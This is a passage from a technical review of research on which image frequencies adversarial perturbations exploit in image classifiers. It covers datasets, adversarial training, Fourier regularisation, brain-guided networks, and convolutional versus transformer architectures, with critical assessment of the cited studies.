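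The test has other weaknesses. Maiya and colleagues present the results as maps without numbers, so it is hard to judge how far the spectra moved. A bicubic filter can also weaken the finest remaining detail, leaving the network less to learn from at the highest frequencies. Shrinking ImageNet's images also leaves it with 1,000 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. The result counts against image size as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the statistics of the images or the choice of classes matters more.

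The classes may well matter, since a network only has to learn features that separate its labels. This could explain why *A Spectral Perspective* found that low frequencies mattered more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the images in both datasets are the same size. Training one architecture on the same photographs with different sets of labels would test this.

Image size may also affect how vulnerable a network is without affecting which frequencies it uses. Pan and Zufelt (2020) compared MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that image size and contrast strongly influenced the success of attacks and defences. They didn't measure spectra, so their result doesn't conflict with the evidence from SVHN.

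### How well the DCT matches the features

All the margin measurements depend on dividing images into DCT frequencies, which match the discriminative features only roughly. A feature such as the outline of a wheel combines many frequencies and has a particular position, while each DCT wave covers the whole image. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, notes that a better-matched set of directions would probably show a sharper contrast between small and large margins, but is hard to find without knowing the features in advance. Still, the method probably did not miss a strong preference for low over high frequencies on CIFAR-10, where the margins were even, because it clearly detected one after low-pass training.

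The narrow range of datasets is a more serious limit. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran the swap on only three, and under standard training only the MNIST and ImageNet results could be conclusive. They retrained only one network for ImageNet. Later work has added few new kinds of image. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, from 2025, uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the same three datasets as *A Spectral Perspective* two years earlier. Results from digits and everyday photographs may not apply to medical scans and satellite images, which can have very different spectra and whose classification can depend on different details.

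## How the training method changes the spectrum

Adversarial training can greatly change a network's adversarial perturbations, even when the architecture and training images stay the same. On CIFAR-10, SVHN, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to low or low-to-middle frequencies. They are also much more robust to attacks, but the low-frequency bias probably explains little or none of this robustness. When researchers gave networks such a bias by other means, the networks gained little or no protection.

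### Three kinds of training on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues used a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 to compare standard training, adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds independent random noise to every pixel of the training images. PGD perturbations against the standard-trained network were spread almost evenly over the spectrum, but those against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, and their spectrum resembled that of the images.

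The heat maps changed in the same direction. When the researchers added waves of L2 length 4, the other two networks made far fewer errors than the standard-trained one at high frequencies, but somewhat more at the very lowest. The researchers also tested filtered random noise of length 8. When the noise contained only waves of at most one cycle per image in each direction, the standard-trained network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

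This loss of robustness at the lowest frequencies was measured with very large, random noise. The noise has length 8, more than four times the length of any perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training makes small low-frequency attacks easier, and the margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured suggest that it makes them harder.

Yin and colleagues also tested the three networks on images with common kinds of damage at five severity levels. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies, while shot noise (the grain typical of dim light) and glass blur affect higher ones more.

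| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that both methods trade robustness at low frequencies for robustness at high ones. For adversarial training, the fog result supports this, but the contrast result doesn't. The adversarially trained network is less accurate on undamaged images to begin with, but changing the contrast lowers its accuracy by only 10 points, compared with 14 for the standard-trained network.

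### Why flat noise produces a low-frequency bias

Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency, so it may seem odd that training on it makes a network ignore high frequencies in particular. A linear model shows how this can happen. In linear regression, adding noise of variance σ² to the inputs has the same average effect as adding σ²‖w‖² to the squared error, where w is the list of weights. If the waves in the images are uncorrelated and wave f has variance s², the noise multiplies the best weight for that wave by

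s² / (s² + σ²)

Photographs have much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, so the high-frequency weights shrink the most. If a wave of 1 cycle has variance 100, then under the 1/f² law a wave of 16 cycles has variance 0.39. Noise of variance 1 reduces the weight on the 1-cycle wave by 1% and the weight on the 16-cycle wave by 72%.

Adversarial training has a similar effect on a linear classifier. The worst perturbation with L2 norm at most ε lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₂, so training discourages large weights. A classifier needs large weights to use faint patterns, and in photographs most faint patterns are at high frequencies. If this argument is right, the bias should also be toward whichever frequencies have the most energy in the training images. This fits a result from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who found that perturbations moved to high frequencies when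 they swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images.

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise shifted the gradient spectrum only slightly towards low frequencies, while adversarial training gave it a clear low-frequency peak. The heat maps of Yin and colleagues, however, show a large effect for both kinds of training. One likely reason for the difference is that the heat maps use large waves, with about the same norm as the noise used in training, whereas a gradient describes the response to very small changes. A network could become robust to large random waves and still be sensitive to a small, well-chosen one.

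### Low-frequency perturbations but high-frequency margins

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against L2 PGD and used an existing adversarially trained network for ImageNet. Margins were much larger than after standard training, and on all three datasets they grew most at high frequencies, even though adversarial training may mostly use low-frequency perturbations.

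| Dataset and network | L2 budget in training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 98% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1 | 83% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 58% | 35% |

On CIFAR-10, this happened although the training perturbations had hardly any energy at high frequencies in any epoch. The ImageNet result is even more surprising, because the margin grew most at high frequencies. The standard-trained network's margin there was already much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training, so no training perturbation could have reached the boundary in that direction.

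They argue that small shifts in the training images can hide features from a network, including features in directions the shifts don't affect. They had seen a similar effect in artificial data with a narrow gap and wide stripes. Raising the gap's size parameter from below 0.2 to above 0.5 was enough to remove the boundaries along the stripes, which repeated every 20 units.

In a second experiment, the researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced 100 of its training images with versions perturbed by DeepFool, keeping the correct labels. After further training, the boundary was much further from those 100 images but had changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images. Accuracy stayed at 90%. This confirms that a few small shifts can move a boundary, but the boundary moved in the direction of the shifts, so the experiment doesn't show that low-frequency shifts can remove high-frequency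 boundaries.

There may be a simpler explanation. For a linear classifier, the margin within a set of directions S is

margin = |w·x| / ‖w_S‖

where w_S is the part of the weights within S. The best L2 perturbation is proportional to w, so its energy within S is proportional to ‖w_S‖². If the classifier is a tenth as sensitive to a high-frequency group as to a low-frequency one, the perturbation has a hundredth as much energy in the high group, and the margin there is ten times as long. Low-frequency perturbations and large high-frequency margins are then two signs of the same weights. If a high-frequency weight started to grow during training, the attack would use it at once and training would push it back down, so the perturbations could have very little energy at high frequencies and still keep those weights small. Real networks are not linear, so both explanations may be partly right.

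### Does reliance move from high to low?

Several researchers have described adversarial training as moving a network's reliance from high frequencies to low ones. Maiya and colleagues object that this description fits CIFAR-10 but not datasets in general, and support the objection with three measurements on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet:

- **Gradients.** On CIFAR-10, the largest values moved from high to low frequencies after adversarial training. On the other two datasets, where they were already lower, adversarial training only concentrated them further.
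- **Attacks on single frequencies.** On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reversed the trend, so that low-frequency attacks did the most damage. On the other datasets the overall trend stayed the same, and robustness improved across the spectrum.
- **Removing one frequency from clean images.** Zifan Wang and colleagues had used this test on CIFAR-10 to argue for a shift from high to low. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, where the scores already favoured low frequencies, adversarial training changed them at all frequencies.

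The objection is right about where networks start, and a network that never relied mainly on high frequencies can't move away from them in the way the usual description implies. But this is only weak evidence against a tendency towards lower frequencies, since the gradients became more concentrated at the low end on all three datasets. Krishnamachari and colleagues found low-frequency peaks after adversarial training on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and in several architectures. Summing over rings favours high frequencies, so it can't have produced these peaks. A low-frequency bias would also help explain why the adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Sharma and colleagues studied were still vulnerable to low-frequency attacks.

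Adversarially trained networks still make some use of high frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports how a ResNet-18 performed on unattacked images that had been low-pass filtered.

| Dataset and filter | Standard training | Training on low-pass images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unfiltered | 94% | 92% | 82% |
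| CIFAR-10, lower half of frequencies | 47% | 91% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, lowest quarter | 18% | 45% | 58% |
| TinyImageNet, unfiltered | 60% | 56% | 47% |
| TinyImageNet, lower half of frequencies | 18% | 57% | 32% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network lost little accuracy with only the lower half of the frequency range in each direction, and it was the most accurate of the three networks with only the lowest quarter. On TinyImageNet, it lost almost a third of its accuracy with only the lower half. In the same study, perturbations against adversarially trained networks tended towards low frequencies on every dataset, but on TinyImageNet their high-frequency part still did some damage.

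### Adversarial training at chosen frequencies

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack determines which frequencies the perturbations contain. Maiya and colleagues instead restricted the training perturbations to chosen frequencies. They first trained one network for each of four bands, then 64 networks per dataset, one for each tile frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency.

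The networks generally withstood attacks at the frequencies they had trained on, including low ones. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training on low frequencies protected against a narrower range. As in the paper's other L∞ attacks, some of the perturbation leaked outside the assigned band.

Yin and colleagues found that training a network on low-frequency noise made it more robust to low-frequency waves but did not protect it against fog. They used "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption but a different structure. Accuracy on foggy images fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the mildest and from 74% to 46% at the most severe. Maiya and colleagues misstate this result as a claim that training on low-frequency perturbations did not help against those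 frequencies. They then present the good results of low-frequency training as evidence against that claim.

Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. The single-frequency networks of Maiya and colleagues don't contradict this, because a network can resist small perturbations at a frequency without ignoring that frequency.

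### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Maiya and colleagues asked whether this cost depends on the frequencies in the training perturbations. They split the gradient into a low half and a high half and mixed them with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

δ = λ · α · sign(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(g_high)

At λ = 1, training uses only the low half. They trained ten networks with different values of λ for each dataset.

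On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell as λ increased, but on ImageNet robustness dropped steeply at λ = 0.9. Maiya and colleagues attribute the drop to training that nearly ignores frequencies 32 to 48 at that setting. These frequencies, the lower part of the high half, matter on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because high frequencies matter more on that dataset.

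A related experiment trained two networks with budgets of ε, ε/2, ε/3 and ε/4 across the four bands. The first had the largest budget in the lowest band, and the second had it in the highest. The first behaved most like a network with ordinary adversarial training, while the second had better clean accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that a network needs adversarial training only at the frequencies that matter most, and that λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But their experiments may have varied the strength of the training as well as its frequencies. If an ImageNet network is fairly insensitive to high frequencies, high-frequency perturbations barely raise its loss, and training on them is close to standard training. That would produce high clean accuracy and low robustness, which is what they found. It would also explain why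 CIFAR-10 was the exception. To separate the two effects, one could compare these networks with others trained on unrestricted perturbations under a smaller budget. If those networks reach the same combinations of accuracy and robustness, choosing the frequencies adds little beyond weakening the training.

### Fourier regularisation

Adversarial training changes a network's spectrum as a side effect. Krishnamachari and colleagues change it directly by adding a penalty to the training loss:

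L = L_CE + λ · L_SFS

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. L_SFS depends on P(k), the share of the gradient's power at k cycles per image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty itself depends on a gradient, each training step needs an additional pass of backpropagation. For an image N pixels wide, the four versions are:

| Intended sensitivity | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Low frequencies | Sum of P(k) for k above N/6 |
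| Middle frequencies | Sum of P(k) for k below N/6 or above N/3 |
| High frequencies | Sum of P(k) for k below N/3 |
| All frequencies | Sum of P(k) · log P(k) for k up to N/2 |

On CIFAR-10, the boundaries are at about 5 and 11 cycles. In the last version, P(k) leaves out the corners of the spectrum, and the penalty is smallest when every ring has the same total power. Larger rings contain more waves, so the average power per wave then has to fall roughly as 1/k. This means that even this version favours sensitivity to low frequencies.

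The method changed the spectrum of the gradients as intended, and the spectrum of the perturbations changed too. For example, PGD perturbations against a network trained with the middle-frequency penalty had most of their power at middle frequencies. This is good evidence that the spectrum of an ordinary gradient attack follows the network's sensitivity, because the researchers changed the sensitivity and the perturbations changed with it.

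The penalty also affected accuracy. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, including images that keep only frequencies up to 5 cycles.

| Training | Clean images | Low-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 18.6% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 87.1% | 78.3% |
| Middle-frequency penalty | 90.6% | 46.2% |
| High-frequency penalty | 93.5% | 25.1% |
| All-frequency penalty | 87.9% | 45.0% |
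| Adversarial training | 81.6% | 67.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 19.5% |

The network with the low-frequency penalty did better than the adversarially trained one on both blurred and clean images. A low-frequency bias also reduced clean accuracy less on photographs of ordinary size. On 25 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy was 84.4% with the low-frequency penalty and 84.6% without it, while the all-frequency penalty raised it to 88.5%.

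Regularisation helped against random waves too. When Krishnamachari and colleagues added single waves of L2 length 4 to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy averaged over all frequencies was 31.5% for the standard-trained network, 47.5% with the low-frequency penalty and 54.3% with the middle-frequency one. But these waves were not adversarial perturbations, and the researchers don't report the networks' accuracy under PGD or any other attack.

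There is little reason to expect the penalty to protect much against such attacks, because it acts on how the gradient's power is divided among frequencies, not on the gradient's total size. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with weight 1 on a slow wave and weight 3 on a fast one, swapping the weights would raise the slow wave's share of the best perturbation's energy from 10% to 90%. But the weight vector's length would still be √10, so for an input with the same score, the attacker would need a perturbation of the same length.

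### A low-frequency bias without robustness

Experiments with low-pass-filtered training images are consistent with this. *A Spectral Perspective* compares networks trained on such images with adversarially trained networks under 20-step PGD. Both kinds relied mainly on low frequencies, at least on the two CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset | Training on low-pass images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
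| CIFAR-10 | 0.05% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 27.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 0% | 23.3% |

The study argues that adversarially trained networks use different features within the low-frequency range, such as the outlines of objects. That would explain why they did better when only the lowest quarter of the frequencies was left. The study also proposes a method that improves on adversarial training by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points under attack. It penalises differences, in the frequency domain, between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version, which encourages robustness directly, whatever frequencies the network uses.

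Zhang, Luo and colleagues report the same effect on ImageNet in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*. They retrained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, on images that kept only the lowest frequencies. They then attacked it with PGD restricted to that band and compared it with a standard-trained network under an attack on the same band.

| Frequencies kept (cycles per image) | Retrained network, no attack | Retrained network, attacked | Standard network, attacked |
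|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 45 | 70.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Up to 25 | 66.5% | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| Up to 15 | 58.6% | 0.3% | 17.5% |
| Up to 5 | 34.9% | 0.7% | 50.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on low frequencies alone makes a network less robust. This is true when the attack is limited to the chosen band, but that comparison favours the standard network, which can still use the frequencies outside the band. When the attack could use almost all frequencies, the standard network's accuracy also fell to 0.1%. The safer conclusion is that low-frequency training gave no protection.

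The retrained networks also failed under attacks outside their training band, and the one that kept up to 45 cycles had an accuracy of 0.8%. This seems to conflict with the DenseNet that became almost insensitive to high frequencies after training on low-pass CIFAR-10 images. Leakage could explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' high-frequency L∞ attacks also contained some low frequencies, to which the networks were very vulnerable, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept their perturbations strictly within the band.

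### Networks guided by the visual cortex

Some networks become robust without adversarial training or a deliberate frequency bias. In earlier work, Shao and colleagues trained image classifiers to make the layer just before the output resemble recorded human brain responses from one region of the ventral visual stream, the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects. The later the region, the more robust the network became. Networks guided by random signals or by brain responses to the wrong images did worse.

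In May 2026, Shao and colleagues asked whether a change in frequency reliance could explain this. They measured the spectra of successful PGD perturbations for seven guided networks and three controls, and compared each network with an unguided one. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the change in a band's share of the power and the gain in robustness. The correlation is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and −1 if they are opposite.

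| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Perturbations for the more robust networks had more power below 3.5 cycles and at 28–56 cycles, the band critical for human object recognition. They had less power at 7–14 cycles and in the top octave, so the pattern is not a simple shift from high to low frequencies.

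The four correlations are not independent evidence, because the shares add up to 100% and a network that loses power in one band must gain it in another. All seven guided networks lost power in the top octave, and some of the increase at 28–56 cycles may just result from that loss. With only ten networks, the correlations also can't show which change came first.

To test for a cause, Shao and colleagues gave new networks the same biases directly. They used phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of every wave in an image but shifts its position at random, so edges and shapes disappear. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled everything outside a chosen band, which made that band the most reliable source of information. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes, with five training runs per setting. The robustness score combined accuracy under L∞ PGD at seven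 budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255.

| Band left intact | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles | Worse, and more so with 50% of images than with 30% |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Little change or a slight gain |
| Wider low-frequency ranges | Little change or a slight gain |
| Below 3.5 cycles in some images, 28 to 56 in others | Worse |

The band with the strongest correlation was thus the one that did harm when the researchers favoured it directly. However, the paper's formula centres the filter for the 28–56 band at about 23 cycles, with half its peak strength at 16 and 32. If the training used that filter, it missed most of the intended band. But Shao and colleagues report that the networks came to rely more on the targeted band, so the printed value may be a mistake.

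They also did the reverse, scrambling only one band at a time. Scrambling 28–56 cycles reduced robustness, but scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Coarse structure therefore seems to contribute to robustness, even if relying on it more brings little benefit. Filtering the training images instead of scrambling them did not improve robustness for any band.

In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a larger low-frequency bias did not bring a proportionate gain in robustness. They trained two low-frequency networks from pretrained weights, as they had the guided networks. The first favoured frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Its low-frequency shift was about twice as large as in the guided networks, but it was no more robust than any of the seven. The second favoured a wider mix of low frequencies, and its shift was up to four times as large. It was only as robust as the network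 guided by the lateral occipital area, which had a minimal low-frequency shift.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of learning representations more like those in the brain. They suggest that robustness comes from how a network arranges its categories, and in their earlier work, the guided networks formed groups that were more compact and easier to separate. The frequency-biased networks matched the brain recordings little or no better than ordinary networks did.

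Their experiments changed only the training images, and a frequency bias built into the architecture might work differently. Other researchers have reported better robustness with a fixed low-pass layer in front of the network, but Shao and colleagues point out that such a layer also changes the gradients that a white-box attack relies on. Some of the apparent gain could come from a weaker attack.

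## Whether convolution pushes perturbations towards high frequencies

A network's architecture also affects the spectrum of its adversarial perturbations. Convolutional networks slide small filters, often 3×3 pixels, across the image. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju et al., 2020) argues that this design biases the networks towards high-frequency features. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 support this, as do most later comparisons with other architectures. However, the bias depends on the data, and networks without it are still easy to fool.

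### The argument in three steps

The argument starts with networks that have no nonlinear steps. Whatever its architecture, such a network just computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class. Many sets of weights β can fit the training images equally well, and the architecture influences which set training finds. In 2018, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that fully connected layers, in which every unit sees every pixel, lead to the β with the smallest L2 length. Convolutional layers with filters as wide as the image lead instead to the smallest value of

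‖β̂‖ with exponent 2/L

where β̂ is the DFT of β and L is the number of layers. With two layers, this is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The spectra (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same L2 length, but their sums are 1 and 1.41, so training prefers the first, which uses only one frequency. Convolution therefore favours sparse spectra, and more strongly as the network gets deeper, but nothing in this result favours high frequencies over low ones.

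The second step is that, by the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter that is narrow in space can't be narrow in frequency. On a long row of pixels, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels is about as smooth as a three-pixel filter can be, yet 34% of its energy lies above 1/8 of a cycle per pixel. For a filter that averages 11 pixels, the share is 8%. Ortega Caro and colleagues infer that small filters push networks towards high-frequency features.

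Finally, perturbations should follow the features a network has learned. The researchers tested this by comparing the spectrum of the perturbations with that of the weights, or of the gradient for nonlinear networks. The rank correlations were positive but modest, at 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for nonlinear ones. Their explanation is that an attack needs only enough features to change the label.

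### What the theorem proves

The paper's theorem states that shrinking every filter in a stack of linear convolutions raises the share of high frequencies in the combined filter. For a single filter, the proof uses the inequality

κ(outside S) + κ̂(outside Ω) ≥ C

The first term is the fraction of the filter's L2 length that lies outside a set of pixels S, and the second is the fraction of its spectrum's length that lies outside a low-frequency band Ω. The constant C depends on S and Ω. If the filter fits inside S, the first term is zero, so part of the spectrum must lie outside Ω.

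This sets a minimum for a small filter's high-frequency energy but doesn't bias the filter towards high frequencies. By the same reasoning, the filter must also have some energy outside any narrow high-frequency band. A wide filter can be smooth, but it can also be high-frequency if that fits the data better.

The proof's step from one filter to several is wrong. The spectrum of a stack of filters is the product of their spectra, and the proof uses this to bound the stack's low-frequency share of energy by the product of the individual shares. But it omits dividing by the stack's total energy. The three-pixel average has 66% of its energy below 1/8 of a cycle per pixel, so under this bound three of them in a row could have at most 28% there. They have 90%, because stacking small smoothing filters produces a wider and smoother one.

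The proof also leaves out nonlinear steps and the fully connected layer at the end of the network. The same team's journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that the theory covers only linear models. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore mainly experimental.

### Four architectures on CIFAR-10

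Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, each with one or three hidden layers and with or without nonlinear steps:

- Fully connected networks, in which every unit sees the whole image.
- Full-width convolutional networks, whose filters are as large as the image.
- Small-filter convolutional networks, the usual design.
- Locally connected networks, which look at equally small windows but learn separate weights for each position.

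Perturbations against the small-filter networks had the most energy at high frequencies, especially with three hidden layers. Those against the locally connected networks had much less high-frequency energy, so small windows alone don't produce the effect. The network also has to reuse the same filter at every position. The pattern was similar for other attacks, including L2 attacks.

The researchers then varied the filter size from 3×3 to 32×32 in linear networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10. Networks with larger filters had a smaller share of high frequencies in their learned weights, and the differences were greater in deeper networks. The uncertainty principle alone doesn't predict this effect of depth, because a stack of small filters covers a wider area than a single one. The effect must come partly from how training adjusts the filters.

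The linear networks were only 35–41% accurate and the simple nonlinear ones 52–63%, compared with 92% for a ResNet-18. The experiment isolates the effect of architecture well, but it doesn't show how large that effect is in networks people would use.

### A class signal hidden in the spectrum

Another experiment tested which features each architecture can learn. For each class, the researchers drew a random pattern, kept only the part within a narrow ring of frequencies, and added it to the spectrum of every training and test image of that class. A network that learned to detect the patterns could label the images almost perfectly. The table shows the test accuracy of linear networks. Some of the scores without a signal come from the journal version.

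| Network | Hidden layers | No signal | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 41% | 99.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 41% | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width filters | 1 | 39.8% | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Full-width filters | 3 | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7% | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
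| Small filters | 1 | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small filters | 3 | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

When the signal was at high frequencies, the deep small-filter network reached 98.47%, while the others stayed at about 41–55%. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. A linear network of any of these kinds computes a weighted sum of pixels, so the others could in principle have used the signal too, but the architecture changed which weighted sum training produced.

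It is less clear that small filters bias networks towards high frequencies over low ones. Every network used the low-frequency signal almost perfectly, so the low-frequency results can't show such a bias, and the deep small-filter network did nearly as well with the middle signal as with the high one. The high-frequency signal was also a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, because high frequencies are weaker in photographs. Small-filter networks may just learn faint patterns faster than the others, in which case longer training might have narrowed the gap between them.

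An earlier version of the test, in which the signal occupied a random 20% or 10% of all frequencies, supports the first step of the argument. When the share fell from 20% to 10%, the accuracy of a linear full-width network rose from 70% to 80%, while that of a linear fully connected network fell from 53% to 45%. Nonlinear versions of both networks showed the same contrast, so the preference for sparse spectra probably isn't limited to linear networks.

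### How the data and the architecture combine

The high-frequency bias did not appear on MNIST, perhaps because networks don't need high frequencies when the coarse shape of a digit is enough. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of useful high-frequency information in MNIST, but this is too strong, since a network can recognise nearly every digit from the higher frequencies alone.

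Caro and colleagues extended the comparison to five datasets, measuring each perturbation's half-power frequency, below which half of its energy lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, perturbations had higher half-power frequencies for networks with small filters than for networks with full-width ones, but MNIST and Fashion-MNIST did not follow this pattern. Ordinary networks trained on SVHN are mainly sensitive to low frequencies. This is consistent with the SVHN result, because a small-filter network can have higher-frequency perturbations than other networks and still be most vulnerable at low frequencies.

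The architecture thus seems to shift a spectrum whose general shape depends on the data. This would explain why, in the frequency-swap experiment, the vulnerable frequencies moved with the image content but were not exactly mirrored. It also fits the differences between datasets that Maiya and colleagues found. They repeated their measurements on VGG-16, but that network uses 3×3 filters, as ResNet-18 mostly does, so the agreement is weak evidence about the effect of convolution.

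### Larger filters in larger networks

Later experiments changed the filter size in more capable networks. In *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs*, Liang, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-34 networks to classify gender in photographs of faces. Enlarging only the first layer's filters, from 3×3 to 11×11, moved the perturbations towards lower frequencies. One layer can have this effect because later layers receive only the first layer's output. Attackers also needed larger perturbations to fool the networks with larger filters, although accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

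With the network held fixed, perturbations had less high-frequency energy for photographs of Black people than for those of other groups, and less for men than for women. These differences must therefore come from the images.

However, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares 64 combinations of filter sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and finds that larger filters don't generally improve robustness. They began to make a noticeable difference when the images were enlarged to 128×128 pixels, but robustness on enlarged images was worse overall, so the paper still recommends 3×3 filters.

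Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, studied RepLKNet, an ImageNet network with filters of up to 31×31 pixels. They added random noise in one frequency band at a time. A ResNet was most damaged by high-frequency noise, whereas a vision transformer was most damaged by low-frequency noise. RepLKNet lost at most 6% of accuracy over most of the range. When they replaced its large filters with 3×3 ones and retrained it in the same way, the accuracy loss from noise at 0.35 cycles per pixel rose from 5.0 to 10.6 points.

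This test measures sensitivity to random noise, but it is one of the better-controlled comparisons because only the filters changed. Perturbations made on another model still fooled RepLKNet 39% of the time at a budget of 0.03 and 59% at 0.1.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and relates all the patches to one another. It uses almost no convolution, although the step that turns patches into numbers applies the same weights to every patch, like a convolution that moves one patch at a time.

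Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. All had lower-frequency perturbations than a ResNet-18, though smaller patches gave higher frequencies. Giving each patch position its own weights lowered the frequencies further. The researchers stopped training the ResNet-18 at about 80% accuracy to match the transformers. Its perturbations moved from low to high frequencies during training, so a fully trained ResNet-18 would probably have differed even more from the transformers.

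None of this protected the transformers. PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each of the 18 networks in the study. A weaker attack might have revealed differences in robustness, but the result shows that removing the high-frequency bias is not enough to defend a network.

Caro and colleagues found the same order in pretrained ImageNet models. Convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequencies, transformers had the lowest, and networks that combine the two designs fell in between. These models also differ in their training, so the comparison is less controlled than the one on CIFAR-10.

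The June 2025 study *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* examined which frequencies make adversarial attacks succeed. It tested FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 for the L∞ attacks. The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet, and the transformers were ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. The researchers low-pass filtered both clean and attacked images, then gradually restored the higher frequencies.

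For the convolutional networks, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% as higher frequencies were added back, then fell to zero. At low frequencies, these networks did about equally well on clean and attacked images. The transformers were already 10–20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies. The study concludes that attacks reduce accuracy mainly through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

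Blurring may exaggerate this contrast. A standard ResNet-18 already mislabels most images when they are heavily blurred, so a perturbation has few correct answers left to change. A transformer that classifies blurred images more accurately would show a larger gap even if its perturbation had the same spectrum. The study's other test, which swaps frequencies between clean and attacked images, avoids this problem. It confirmed the result for a standard ResNet-18, but the study doesn't report this test for transformers.

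An attack that can choose its frequencies gives similar results. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked ImageNet models by shifting the phases of an image's frequency components. The changes were concentrated at high frequencies for a ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for the transformers. Restricting the attack to the highest frequency band made it more effective against the ResNet-50 but least effective against ViT-B. The unrestricted attack could have made the same changes to the ResNet-50's images, so its weaker result must reflect a less successful search. The transformers resisted pixel changes better but were more vulnerable to phase changes, so they were not more robust overall.

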